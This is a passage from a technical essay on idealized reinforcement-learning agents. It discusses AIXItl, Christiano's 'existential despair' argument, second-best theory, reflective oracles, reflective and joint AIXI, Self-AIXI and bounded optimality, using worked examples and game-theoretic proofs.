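One commenter replied that the tiny program wins because its author knew the rules. A learner that could overwrite its own program would probably destroy itself long before it learned what Omega wanted. That risk is a good reason not to connect AIXItl's output directly to its program, but it doesn't make AIXItl the best possible program for Rob.

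Another commenter suggested running AIXItl in a virtual machine inside a wrapper, where its action in each cycle is an entire program for Rob. The wrapper saves a backup of AIXItl, runs the new program until it stops, and then restores AIXItl from the backup. AIXItl can then learn to win as if it were outside the game, programming a robot. The commenter admitted that AIXItl would have no control over the backup and wouldn't understand that losing it meant death. The wrapper solves this game, but its designer had to work out what Rob needed to change about himself and give AIXItl a way to change it. Soares answered that Hutter designed AIXItl to be at least as good as any program within its limits, and that a physical AIXItl lacks this property however we connect it.

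He also describes a more realistic game, in which Omega can detect AIXItl's thinking. Rob can either cooperate or exploit Omega after a long calculation. Omega can measure the temperature of Rob's computer and refuses to cooperate if it heats up.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2 each | 1 each |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | 1 each |

A robot that stays cool earns 2. AIXItl runs its $2^l$ programs in every cycle, whatever it decides to do, so it always heats up and earns 1. A wrapper would help only if AIXItl could finish computing before Omega measured the temperature. Increasing l brings AIXItl closer to AIXI but also makes the computer hotter.

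### An agent that doubts its own actions

In Soares's games, AIXItl wrongly assumes that its program is outside the world. An agent that learned where its program really was might do even worse, as Paul Christiano argues in *AIXI and Existential Despair*.

He imagines an approximation of AIXI running in an indestructible box, with one wire bringing in percepts and another carrying out actions. The laws and initial conditions of its universe have a short description. Once the agent has that description, it can explain its percepts in two ways:

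- **Model 1.** Physics governs everything except the output wire, which carries whatever actions the agent chooses.
- **Model 2.** Physics governs everything, including the output wire. The agent's chosen actions play no part in the model.

Both models predict every percept correctly. Model 2 does so because its simulated universe contains the computer in the box, and the simulated computer puts the right signals on the wire. But Model 1 has to specify where in the universe to insert the agent's actions. Christiano supposes that this takes about 10,000 bits, so Model 2 has about $2^{10000}$ times the weight.

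In Model 2, the percepts are the same whatever the agent does, so every action has the same value. The model therefore doesn't affect the agent's choice, even though the agent is nearly certain that it is true. The choice depends on the remaining models, and Model 1 has very little weight even among these. In another model, the agent's actions might have no effect unless it outputs one particular 19-bit string, which earns a large reward. If this exception takes 50 extra bits to specify, the model is still $2^{9950}$ times as probable as Model 1. An agent that found this model would output the string, fail to get the large reward, and move on to the next string. Christiano expects the agent's behaviour to be almost completely arbitrary.

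This can't happen to AIXI itself, since no program can contain AIXI. It could happen to an approximation, but Christiano thinks poor inference might prevent it. The agent can't simulate its own computer in full, so it can't check most of Model 2's predictions about the output wire, though it can easily check Model 1's. If it treats each unchecked bit as a possible error, Model 2 loses probability with every step, and the agent keeps believing its actions matter.

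He doubts this protection would last. A sensible reasoner would give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that physics sets every bit correctly, as people do when they conclude that brains obey physics without simulating a brain. The agent might also observe its own circuits, and then Model 1 would explain little that Model 2 doesn't. If he is right, better reasoning would make the agent act worse.

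Wyeth objects that AIXI's environment programs receive the agent's actions as input, so a program gains nothing by computing them. The objection is strongest when the agent models a single laboratory, because Model 2 would then have to include the agent's own program, which might take millions of bits, while Model 1 only needs to specify where the actions go. The objection is weaker in Christiano's example, where a short description of the universe already includes the agent.

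Wyeth thinks the argument applies mainly to agents whose actions can be corrupted, or to versions of AIXI that predict their actions and percepts together. Suwandi warns that a model trained on whole transcripts of an agent's interactions also learns actions and responses together, and cites a proof by Wyeth and Hutter that AIXI's guarantees can fail in this joint setting.

Other readers replied that the strange models should cancel out, because for every model that rewards a given string there is one of about the same length that punishes it. But the cancellation would have to be almost exact. If the rewarding model took 50 extra bits and the punishing one 51, the difference would still outweigh Model 1 by a factor of $2^{9949}$. The argument depends on guesses about which programs are short, and nobody has built an agent good enough to test any of this, but it does show a specific way that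 better inference could make an AIXI-like agent worse.

### The second best

Economists have a general theory of cases like this. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one condition for an optimum can't be met, meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer best.

Suppose a factory is the only seller of a product. Buyers value another unit at 10 minus the number already sold. Each unit costs 2 to make and causes 6 in pollution damage, which nobody can tax. The best output is 2 units, where buyers value another unit at its full cost of 8. The monopolist makes 4, because selling more would lower the price too much. If we broke up the monopoly, competition would bring the price down to the production cost of 2, as textbooks recommend, and output would rise to 8.

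| Output | Net benefit, including pollution |
|---|---|
| 2 units (best possible) | 2 |
| 4 units (monopoly) | 0 |
| 8 units (competition) | −16 |

Competition is part of the optimum if the government taxes pollution, but without the tax it makes matters worse.

AIXI is optimal when its model covers every computable environment, it plans to the end of its life, and its actions are inputs to the world from outside. A physical machine can't fully meet any of these conditions, so engineers can't assume that a step towards meeting one of them is an improvement.

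AIXI never acts at random, because its calculation already includes the value of information. Suppose an experiment loses the agent 1 point but reveals something worth 0.1 points in every later cycle. With 1,000 cycles left, AIXI calculates a gain of about 100 points and does the experiment. A machine that can look only eight cycles ahead calculates a gain of only 0.8 points, less than the 1 point it would lose, so it never does the experiment. It does better if it sometimes acts at random. Veness and colleagues ran into this problem and made their agent sometimes act at random while it was learning.

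More thorough planning can also hurt. Suppose a model assigns the right value to 999 plans but assigns the highest value to a thousandth plan that would be disastrous. A planner that examines ten of these plans at random has a 1% chance of choosing the disastrous one, while a planner that examines all of them, as AIXI would, always chooses it.

The theory doesn't imply that partial improvements usually do harm. More search and more experience did improve the agent that played Pac-Man. But nothing in Pac-Man could damage the computer it ran on, and the game restarted whenever a ghost caught the agent. The argument Veness and colleagues give for long-run success also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. Their results are evidence that resembling AIXI helps when the agent is separate from its environment, as AIXI assumes, but they don't show what happens when that assumption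 fails.

### Consulting every chess player

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects to calling practical machines approximations of AIXI at all. Theories like Solomonoff induction start with a set S of practical strategies, such as everything a computer program can do. They then define an ideal rule R, roughly "find the best strategy in S, given what you have observed, and follow it". R performs very well, but it isn't in S, because no program can carry out the search.

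Any agent we can build is a single member of S. If it weighs hypotheses by simplicity, or averages the predictions of several models, it does so inside one program, which is one of infinitely many candidates in Solomonoff's theory. On this view, the theory describes only the extra advantage of searching through all the candidates, which no real agent can have.

For example, one way to play chess well would be to consult every chess player in the world and weight their suggestions by their past results. A grandmaster may often play the moves this method would produce, but that doesn't mean they are following it, even approximately.

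One reader answered that chess programs do approximate an impossible ideal when they search part of Shannon's tree. nostalgebraist replied by comparing two series for π. Ten terms of $4 - \tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{4}{5} - \dots$ give about 3.04, while ten terms of $3 + \tfrac{4}{2\cdot3\cdot4} - \tfrac{4}{4\cdot5\cdot6} + \dots$ give about 3.142. Both series converge to π, so their limit can't explain why one is so much more accurate after ten terms. Similarly, the fact that a program is a cut-down version of an optimum doesn't explain why it works.

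Veness and colleagues' agent partly supports nostalgebraist's view. They took from AIXI's formula the idea of combining a mixture of models with a search through possible futures, but the parts that made this fast came from elsewhere. Context tree weighting was an existing prediction method, and their tree search extended one that had worked well on other large problems. A version that ran random programs instead would be closer to AIXI but almost useless.

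Another reader defended AIXI better, with an example from computer vision. An engineer can start with an ideal method for tracking a moving camera and add assumptions until it runs fast enough. If the system then fails, the engineer can look for the cause among those assumptions. AIXI can help in this way even if it doesn't explain why a particular program works. But the list of assumptions also has to include the boundary between agent and world, which is already built into AIXI's formula.

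nostalgebraist later accepted that versions of AIXI that can reason about their equals escape part of the objection, but noted that they still don't explain what makes a real robot well or badly designed.

### Ranking robots

A defender can treat AIXI only as a standard for judging real machines, not as a design for building them. On this view, we compare a real robot's reward with what AIXI would earn in the same situation if it ran on an impossible computer outside the world, and a smaller gap means a better robot.

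We can test this on three robots that protect their hardware differently. They work in a laboratory where tools sometimes fall from a shelf. A falling tool can wreck a chip in a thin casing, but not one in a steel casing. Two of the robots run the same program, which does nothing about the shelf. Each of them earns an average reward of 1 per cycle if its chip survives, and 0.1 if a tool soon wrecks it. The third robot spends a twentieth of its time securing the tools and always earns 0.95.

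Suppose the Legg-Hutter score depends on just two environments, one in which falling tools are harmless and one in which they end the robot's work. As with the anvil, how the score ranks agents depends on how many more bits it takes to describe the dangerous environment than the harmless one.

| Robot | Score, 10 extra bits | Score, 2 extra bits | Reward in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, thin casing | 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
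| Careless, steel casing | 0.999 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Careful, thin casing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The two careless robots always have the same score, because the score depends only on the policy and theirs is the same. The casing counts as part of the environment, and a defender can reasonably say that a standard of intelligence should ignore it, since a casing doesn't make a robot more intelligent. But with ten extra bits, the score also ranks the careful robot below the careless one whose chip will soon be wrecked.

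The defender can avoid this by ranking the robots only in the laboratory where they work. That gives the right order, with the steel casing first and the careless robot in the thin casing last. But the robots' rewards alone give that order, and AIXI adds only an upper limit. AIXI would earn a fixed amount here, at most 1 per cycle, and ranking the robots by how far they fall short of it gives the same order as ranking them by reward.

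AIXI would be a misleading guide to action even here. If it controlled a robot in this laboratory from outside, it would have no chip that a falling tool could hit, so it would have no reason to secure the shelf. A thinly cased robot that copied all of AIXI's moves would soon be wrecked.

The same difficulty affects hardware protection that looks much more like part of a mind. Suppose a robot regularly stops work to check its memory for errors. The Legg-Hutter score includes the lost working time in every environment. But it assumes that the robot follows its policy perfectly whether or not it checks, so checking can raise the score only in environments that happen to represent memory errors as changes to the robot's commands or rewards.

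## Can AIXI be put inside its own hypothesis class?

A robot that works among robots of the same model needs hypotheses about how they will behave. AIXI has no correct hypotheses about other AIXI agents, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute what an AIXI agent will do. Adding AIXI's policy to the class may change that policy, because it depends on what the class contains. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this problem for two agents. If agent 2 adds agent 1's policy to its hypotheses, agent 2's beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. Agent 1 then has to add that new policy, which may change agent 1's best policy, and so on without end.

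Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, after a condition that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993. A solution is a set of policies that contains the best policies for agents who think everyone's policy comes from that set. The set also has to be large enough that the agents have something to learn. A set containing only one Nash equilibrium meets the first condition, but the agents know from the start what everyone will do. The set of all policies is too large, because no prior can give every member a positive probability.

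Giving both agents more computing power doesn't help. If both have a device that decides whether any ordinary program halts, each can predict ordinary programs, but the other agent is no longer one, because it has the device too. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduces a different kind of device, which can answer questions about machines that use it.

### Matching pennies

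A reflective oracle takes a machine M and a number p between 0 and 1, and answers 1 or 0. The machine may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle. For a machine that always finishes with a 0 or a 1, the oracle has to obey two rules:

$$P(M \text{ outputs } 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the oracle answers } 1$$

$$P(M \text{ outputs } 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the oracle answers } 0$$

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

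The game of matching pennies shows why the exception matters. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the coins match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. If player 1 shows heads, player 2 foresees this and shows tails. But then player 1 should have foreseen that and shown tails as well. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. If each player tries to predict by running the other's code, neither run ever ends.

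If both players can use a reflective oracle, player 1 can ask about a machine that runs player 2's program and outputs 1 if the result is heads. Player 2 can ask about a machine that runs player 1's program and outputs 1 if the result is tails. Both use p = 1/2 and show heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0. Each program makes only one oracle query, so it always halts.

| Probability that player 2 shows heads | Player 1 shows | Player 2 then shows | Consistent? |
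|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | Heads | Tails | No |
| Less than 1/2 | Tails | Heads | No |
| Exactly 1/2 | Either | Either | Yes |

Only the last row is possible. Player 2 can show heads half the time only if the oracle answers player 2's question at random, which it may do only if player 1 shows tails exactly half the time. So both players show heads and tails with equal probability, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

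Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium in every game. An agent with a reflective oracle doesn't need a separate list of players, because the program that describes its environment includes its opponents. Conventional game theory starts from such a list and treats players as special objects, although real players are ordinary parts of the world.

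### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle must answer infinitely many questions, many of which depend on its other answers, so it isn't obvious that a consistent set of answers exists. A machine built to contradict the oracle shows how the proof works. The machine queries the oracle about whether the machine will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. So the correct answer is 1 when q is below 1/2 and 0 when q is above 1/2.

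We need a value of q that equals its own correct answer, which is a point where the graph of the correct answer against q meets the diagonal. The correct answer is 1 when q is below 1/2 and 0 when q is above it, so the graph doesn't meet the diagonal on either side. At q = 1/2 the machine is exactly at the threshold, so every answer from 0 to 1 is allowed. These answers form a vertical line on the graph, which the diagonal crosses at 1/2.

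The general proof does this for all questions at once.

1. Write a list that gives, for every question, the probability that the oracle answers 1, and for every machine, the probability that it outputs 1.
2. Correct the list. Each answer becomes 1 if the machine's listed probability is above the threshold and 0 if it is below, and may be anything at the threshold. Each machine's probability is recalculated by following one step of its computation.
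3. If a list is one of its own permitted corrections, its answers describe a reflective oracle.
4. Any average of two permitted corrections is also permitted, so there are no gaps. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that a list of this kind exists.

The proof doesn't give a way to find the list, but Leike and colleagues showed that a program can find one in the limit. At stage k the program considers partial oracles, which answer only the first k questions, using probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It checks whether a partial oracle is consistent with what the machines do in their first k steps, then extends it if it passes and backs up if it fails. At least one chain of partial oracles never fails, so the program's choice at each stage eventually settles, though nobody can tell when. At stage 10 the search space already contains $1025^{10}$ partial oracles,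 or about $10^{30}$.

Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle can't decide, for every program, whether it halts. If it could, a machine could use it to calculate a limit-computable oracle's answer about that machine, and then do the opposite. The reflective oracle's random answers leave out just enough information to prevent this.

### Reflective AIXI

In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the oracle to build a version of AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are machines that may consult the oracle. Otherwise it works like AIXI. To choose between actions a and b, it asks the oracle whether a certain machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The machine is built to output 1 with probability

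$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(a)-V(b)+1\big)$$

where V is the value of each action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is above 1/2 exactly when a is better. If the two values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and either action will do. Reflective AIXI therefore avoids the problem of ties, which is one of the reasons that AIXI is so hard to compute.

The whole procedure is a machine that consults the oracle, so the agent is now the same kind of machine as its hypotheses. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that the class contains environments with other equally powerful agents, as well as any variation on the agent's policy that a machine with the oracle can compute. Two reflective AIXIs can therefore each assign positive probability to the other's policy.

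Reflective AIXI can be easier to compute than exact AIXI, even though its hypothesis class is larger. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approach reflective AIXI's choices in the limit, while exact AIXI isn't limit computable for some choices of universal machine. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a strong point in favour of the reflective approach, which they call "perhaps underappreciated".

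The oracle also changes how the agent can represent death, because it assigns any missing probability to actual outputs. If a machine outputs 0 with probability 0.5, outputs 1 with probability 0.25, and otherwise runs forever, a reflective oracle assigns output 0 a probability between 0.5 and 0.75 and gives the rest to output 1. Every environment in the class therefore keeps returning percepts. Reflective AIXI can expect its own death only if some hypothesis represents death with ordinary percepts, such as a reward of zero forever.

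### What these agents learn to play

Suppose reflective AIXIs play a game repeatedly, knowing its rules and seeing each other's moves, but not knowing each other's policies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* proves that their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper had suggested this without a full proof. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the next round end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian agent always has at least one best action, so it never needs to randomise. Here the players learn to predict each other until their two options are exactly tied, and the oracle's random answers decide which they choose.

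Game theorists had proved several theorems that seemed to rule out such a result. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every random policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that makes only moves to which the random one gives some minimum probability. The oracle's class doesn't satisfy this assumption, because it contains a policy that at step t queries the oracle for the move of the t-th machine on a list and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is somewhere on the list, so at some step it makes a move to which this policy gives zero probability.

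Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that with small random shifts in the payoffs, exact ties almost never happen, so rational players stop randomising and become exploitable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* replies that its class excludes arbitrary real-valued shifts, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values tie exactly. This is a valid answer to the theorem, but it shows how much of the result depends on precise adjustments by the oracle.

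If the players don't know the game either, a grain of truth isn't enough, because they may stop exploring too soon, as AIXI does. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, which keeps the players exploring. The players don't need to know at the start that others exist. For every computable game and every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of the best response to the others tends to 1.

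The proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* requires prior weights that add up to 1, and the usual simplicity weights don't. One easy fix is to give the i-th machine on the list a weight of 1/(i(i+1)). A more serious limitation is that convergence to equilibrium doesn't mean that any player did well, because players who have permanently ruined one another can still be making their best responses.

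### Whose oracle?

Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but many games have several. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to keep left than right, and keeps to whichever side the answer indicates. If the oracle answers "yes" to both, they both keep left, and if it answers "no" to both, they both keep right. The answers are correct in either case. The oracle can also answer both questions at random, in which case the drivers crash half the time.

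Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. Nothing in the definition favours one oracle over another, so the theory doesn't determine what the drivers should do until someone picks an oracle. This is like choosing a universal Turing machine for AIXI's prior, except that every agent has to choose the same oracle. If one driver's oracle produces the equilibrium where both keep left and the other's produces the one where both keep right, they will crash because each is wrongly certain that the other will keep to the same side.

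The results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* depend on agents sharing an oracle, and the paper concedes that it is "hard to see" how to justify this assumption. It suggests that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like one. A highway code serves this purpose for drivers, but only once they have learned it. Agents with reflective oracles must share an oracle before they learn anything about one another.

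### An agent that predicts its own actions

Reflective AIXI can predict other agents like itself, but it still plans its own future actions instead of predicting them. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), defined Self-AIXI, which does predict them. They took their cue from AlphaZero and MuZero, game-playing programs that train a policy on the results of their own searches and then use the policy to guide further search. Self-AIXI chooses

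$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha)$$

where ξ is its mixture of environments, and ζ is a mixture of policies that it uses to predict its own behaviour. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future step. This one has a single maximum, over the next action, and assumes that afterwards the agent will act as ζ predicts. If Self-AIXI expects to play badly later, it still makes the best next move it can. Its record then shows better moves than it expected, so its predictions improve, and the next choice can build on them.

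Catt, Grau and colleagues (2023) claim to prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. The proof assumes that the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers, but the paper gives no example of a class for which this is true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* shows that reflective oracles provide one. The proof also needs a technical condition called "reasonable off-policy", and nobody has proved that even one combination of policies and environments satisfies it. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* repeats the convergence claim with the qualification "under suitable conditions".

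*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates what can go wrong, using an example credited to another researcher. An agent on an island wants to reach the next one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. AIXI assumes that it will make the best choice at every step, so it values the jump at 1 and swims across. Self-AIXI values the jump at the probability it gives to choosing to swim. If that is 0.6, it jumps, finds that it swims, and gives swimming a higher probability next time. If it is 0.4, it stays and learns nothing about what it would do in the water, so it may never leave, even though it would certainly have swum. In Wyeth's view, the technical condition in the convergence proof amounts to the agent knowing in advance that it would swim.

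The same uncertainty about its own actions helps an agent whose hardware is unreliable. Suppose a robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Entering one of these rooms earns a reward of 1 if the robot behaves and 0 if it doesn't, and skipping the room earns 0.5. After eight failures in ten visits, an AIXI that relies on its record of actions attributes the failures to having acted wrongly. It plans to act correctly next time, so it expects to earn 1 and goes back in. An agent that predicts its own actions expects to earn about 0.2 and skips the room.

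Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and percepts together. He shows that its beliefs differ from Self-AIXI's by at most a constant factor if both use the same oracle. Self-AIXI starts out treating itself as separate from the world but can learn that it isn't, and self-reflective AIXI can learn the reverse. Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent nearly certain it will keep choosing well does almost as well as AIXI. He has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated. How much an agent should trust its future self is therefore still open, and the island and radioactive room examples support opposite answers.

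### Agents that resemble each other

A reflective AIXI that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself will defect. Suppose each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. If the copy cooperates with probability q, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2q and defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 2q. Defecting is therefore better by 1 for any q, as long as the agent's choice doesn't affect q. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, which values an action by its effects.

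*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a Google team that includes Hutter, describes agents whose hypotheses, called universes, cover the agent and everything around it together. The agent is therefore uncertain about itself in the same way it is uncertain about the world. When it considers an action, it estimates what else would probably be true if it took that action, which is evidential decision theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, if the agent expects the other player to make the same choice with probability c, cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 3 − 2c. The agent cooperates if c is above 0.75, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself, for which c is 1.

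The paper proves that an agent with a simplicity prior always expects some similarity between itself and the other player, even if its designer doesn't tell it about any. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions, because the agents' programs compress well together. For example, suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, and specifying that the other agent runs the same program takes another 20. The simplicity prior then gives a match a probability of about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million, compared with $2^{-1000}$ if the two programs were independent. If the agents watch each other make yes-or-no choices that an unrelated program would match half the time, each match doubles the odds that they are copies. After 21 matches the odds are 2 to 1, which makes c about 0.83, and the agent cooperates.

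The paper defines new kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. If the agents have a grain of truth, they converge to playing approximately such an equilibrium. Under further conditions, they approach an embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to the actual similarities between agents. To provide the grain of truth, the paper introduces the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The paper proves that this predictor exists and offers it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

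Many philosophers reject evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist would say that the agent should still defect because its choice doesn't affect the copy's, and that it's a mistake to cooperate just because doing so is evidence that the copy will too. The convergence theorems don't settle this dispute, since they show only what agents that reason evidentially end up doing.

An agent that predicts its own actions can again be certain that it will take a five-dollar bill, and so be unable to evaluate taking the ten. Wyeth notes that his agent never gives any finite history a probability of exactly zero, so it never divides by zero. But if it reads its own source code, the probability it assigns to taking the ten could become tiny. The value it gives the ten would then depend on strange hypotheses about what could make it take the ten. Wyeth leaves the consequences open.

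### Damage, thinking time and upgrades

With a reflective oracle, AIXI can represent some kinds of damage that it couldn't represent before, such as the robot's memory being wiped at step 718. A machine with the oracle can compute what a reflective AIXI does from an empty record, so the hypothesis class contains an environment that ignores the agent's commands after step 718 and moves the robot as a fresh copy would. Reflective AIXI can therefore calculate in advance how much reward it would lose if the memory were wiped.

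Being able to represent damage doesn't make the agent expect it. Reflective AIXI doesn't learn from the oracle that its choices come from a particular chip, and nothing in its definition makes hypotheses about damage to that chip especially short. If the hypothesis that an anvil is fatal needed ten extra bits before, the agent may still drop the anvil. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn from failures it survives, like the robot in the radioactive rooms, but it still has to extrapolate from them to total destruction.

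These agents all have unlimited computation, so they have no use for a calculator, a notepad or a faster chip, and they never have to decide whether to spend another hour on a problem. Wyeth and Hutter call this the "main (serious) limitation" of reflective AIXI and say that it leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which a machine repeatedly makes itself more capable.

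Wyeth, who describes himself as an AIXI enthusiast, no longer believes the theory can directly address limited computation, though he thinks studying approximations might help. He is still interested in how an embedded agent with unlimited computation should act, but warns that the question may not be well defined. Any agent inside a universe with limited computation is limited too, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents could be a "theory of nothing". We could instead imagine computing power growing without limit, but then the answer might depend on whether the agent's power grew faster than the world's.

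### A relaxed ideal or a different one?

Reflective AIXI is a small change to AIXI, comparable to the change from perfect secrecy to semantic security. Its hypotheses are different, but it still averages over them and maximises expected reward. Its class includes every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, whichever oracle we choose. In an ordinary laboratory with no other agents of its kind, it can therefore learn what AIXI could learn, though it may make different choices along the way because its prior is different. This counts as relaxing the ideal. It drops the assumption that an agent must be more powerful than everything around it but keeps the boundary between agent and world.

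The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cooperate with their copies, but reflective AIXI doesn't, even when both know they face a copy and have unlimited computation. The two theories differ on what a rational agent should do, so neither can be an approximation of the other. Wyeth reasonably suggests that the agent in any theory of this kind should behave like AIXI whenever it is separate from its world and can learn that it is. His broken proof was meant to show that self-reflective AIXI does.

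Semantic security also works on real computers, but it is much less clear that reflective AIXI has a practical version that still includes itself among its hypotheses. A partial oracle at stage k treats any machine that needs more than k steps to answer as if it never answers. An agent that has to construct the partial oracle for itself takes far more than k steps, so the oracle can't reliably predict that agent. AIXItl is missing from its own hypotheses for much the same reason. Agents that only looked up the oracle's answers in a finished table might fit within k steps, but whoever built the table would first have to work out how all the agents would respond to one another, which is the problem the agents needed the oracle to solve.

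## What would an ideal look like with the agent inside the world?

Reflective AIXI can reason about agents of its own kind, but it still chooses its actions outside the world and sends them in. Other proposals go further by placing the agent's actions, its thinking time, its memory, or the whole agent inside the world.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct approach is to treat actions and percepts as one sequence and use Solomonoff's method to predict all of it. Wyeth and Hutter defined such an agent, joint AIXI, in 2025. Its hypotheses predict actions as well as percepts, instead of taking actions as inputs. Researchers had usually assumed that such an agent would fail. This assumption motivated reflective AIXI, but nobody had proved it.

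Let $\nu_i$ be the hypotheses, $w_i$ their prior weights and ξ the weighted mixture. If the agent considers action a after history h, it gives the next percept e a probability of

$$\xi(e\mid ha)=\sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}\;\nu_i(e\mid ha)$$

The fraction is the current weight of hypothesis i. It includes the probability that the hypothesis gave to the action, so the agent treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Considering an action shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave it a higher probability.

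Suppose a robot can cross a wet floor or go round it, and gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Either its makers waterproofed it and programmed it to cross wet floors 90% of the time, or they did not waterproof it and programmed it to cross only 10% of the time. Crossing earns 1 if the robot is waterproof and 0 if it isn't, and going round always earns 0.6. AIXI values crossing at 0.5 and goes round. Joint AIXI reasons that if it crosses, it is probably the waterproof model:

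$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=0.9$$

It therefore values crossing at 0.9 and crosses. This would be good reasoning if the makers' program made the choice. But joint AIXI's formula makes it, and no hypothesis in the class describes that formula correctly, so deciding to cross tells the robot nothing about its waterproofing. (Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but it gives policies and environments independent weights, so its actions are not evidence about the environment.)

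### A world that copies the action

Wyeth and Hutter examine joint AIXI's predictions in about the simplest environment possible. The agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. AIXI's hypotheses include a short program for this rule. The program never makes a mistake, so AIXI soon correctly predicts its reward whichever number it outputs.

In joint AIXI, a program that contains the copying rule must also predict the actions. If it treats them as coin tosses, it loses half its weight in every cycle. Its rivals lose weight too, so this alone doesn't show that joint AIXI fails. But Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never converge to the rule's. The probability it assigns to the correct percept falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often.

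They also prove that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 at every step fixes this. The predictions then converge to certainty in every deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, no matter which actions the agent takes. They doubt that this extends to environments with real randomness, but the question is open. They also have no bound like Solomonoff's on the total error.

Together, the two theorems show that the original version goes wrong by continuing to reserve probability for programs that stop producing output. Suppose that at one of the bad steps it gives 0.7 to the copied number and 0.0001 to the other, with 0.2999 missing. Rescaling turns the 0.7 into 0.9999. So in the long run, joint AIXI assigns almost no probability to the wrong number. But if we interpret missing probability as death, it keeps assigning probability to being about to die.

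Both theorems treat the agent's actions as if an adversary chose them. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because joint AIXI's policy is outside its hypothesis class, so they can't easily say what it will do. The failure requires an uncomputable sequence of actions. The best policy here is to output 1 every time, and Solomonoff's predictor easily learns the resulting string of 1s. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would follow this policy or choose a sequence that causes the failure. The positive theorem holds whatever joint AIXI chooses, but it covers only the percepts that follow the actions it takes. An agent can predict those perfectly and still be wrong about what would follow an action it never takes.

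Wyeth and Hutter mention a variant that turns each joint hypothesis into an environment, then scores it only by how well it predicts percepts. The variant's mixture assigns every percept sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture assigns it, so the variant does learn the copying rule. But it loses the distinctive feature of joint AIXI, which is that actions shift weight between hypotheses.

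*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gets stronger guarantees for joint prediction by using a hypothesis class that contains the true universe, including the agent. It also points out that AI agents built on today's foundation models already predict actions and percepts with a single model. In this respect, they resemble joint AIXI more than AIXI.

### The best program for a given machine

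Joint AIXI would still need an impossible computer. Russell and Subramanian (1995) addressed that problem in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, five years before Hutter introduced AIXI. They argue that perfect rationality is an inadequate foundation for AI because no system can achieve it, and they propose bounded optimality instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one for the machine that runs it and the environment it works in.

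Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), write the definition as

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^M}\sum_q p(q)\,u\big(h(\pi,q)\big)$$

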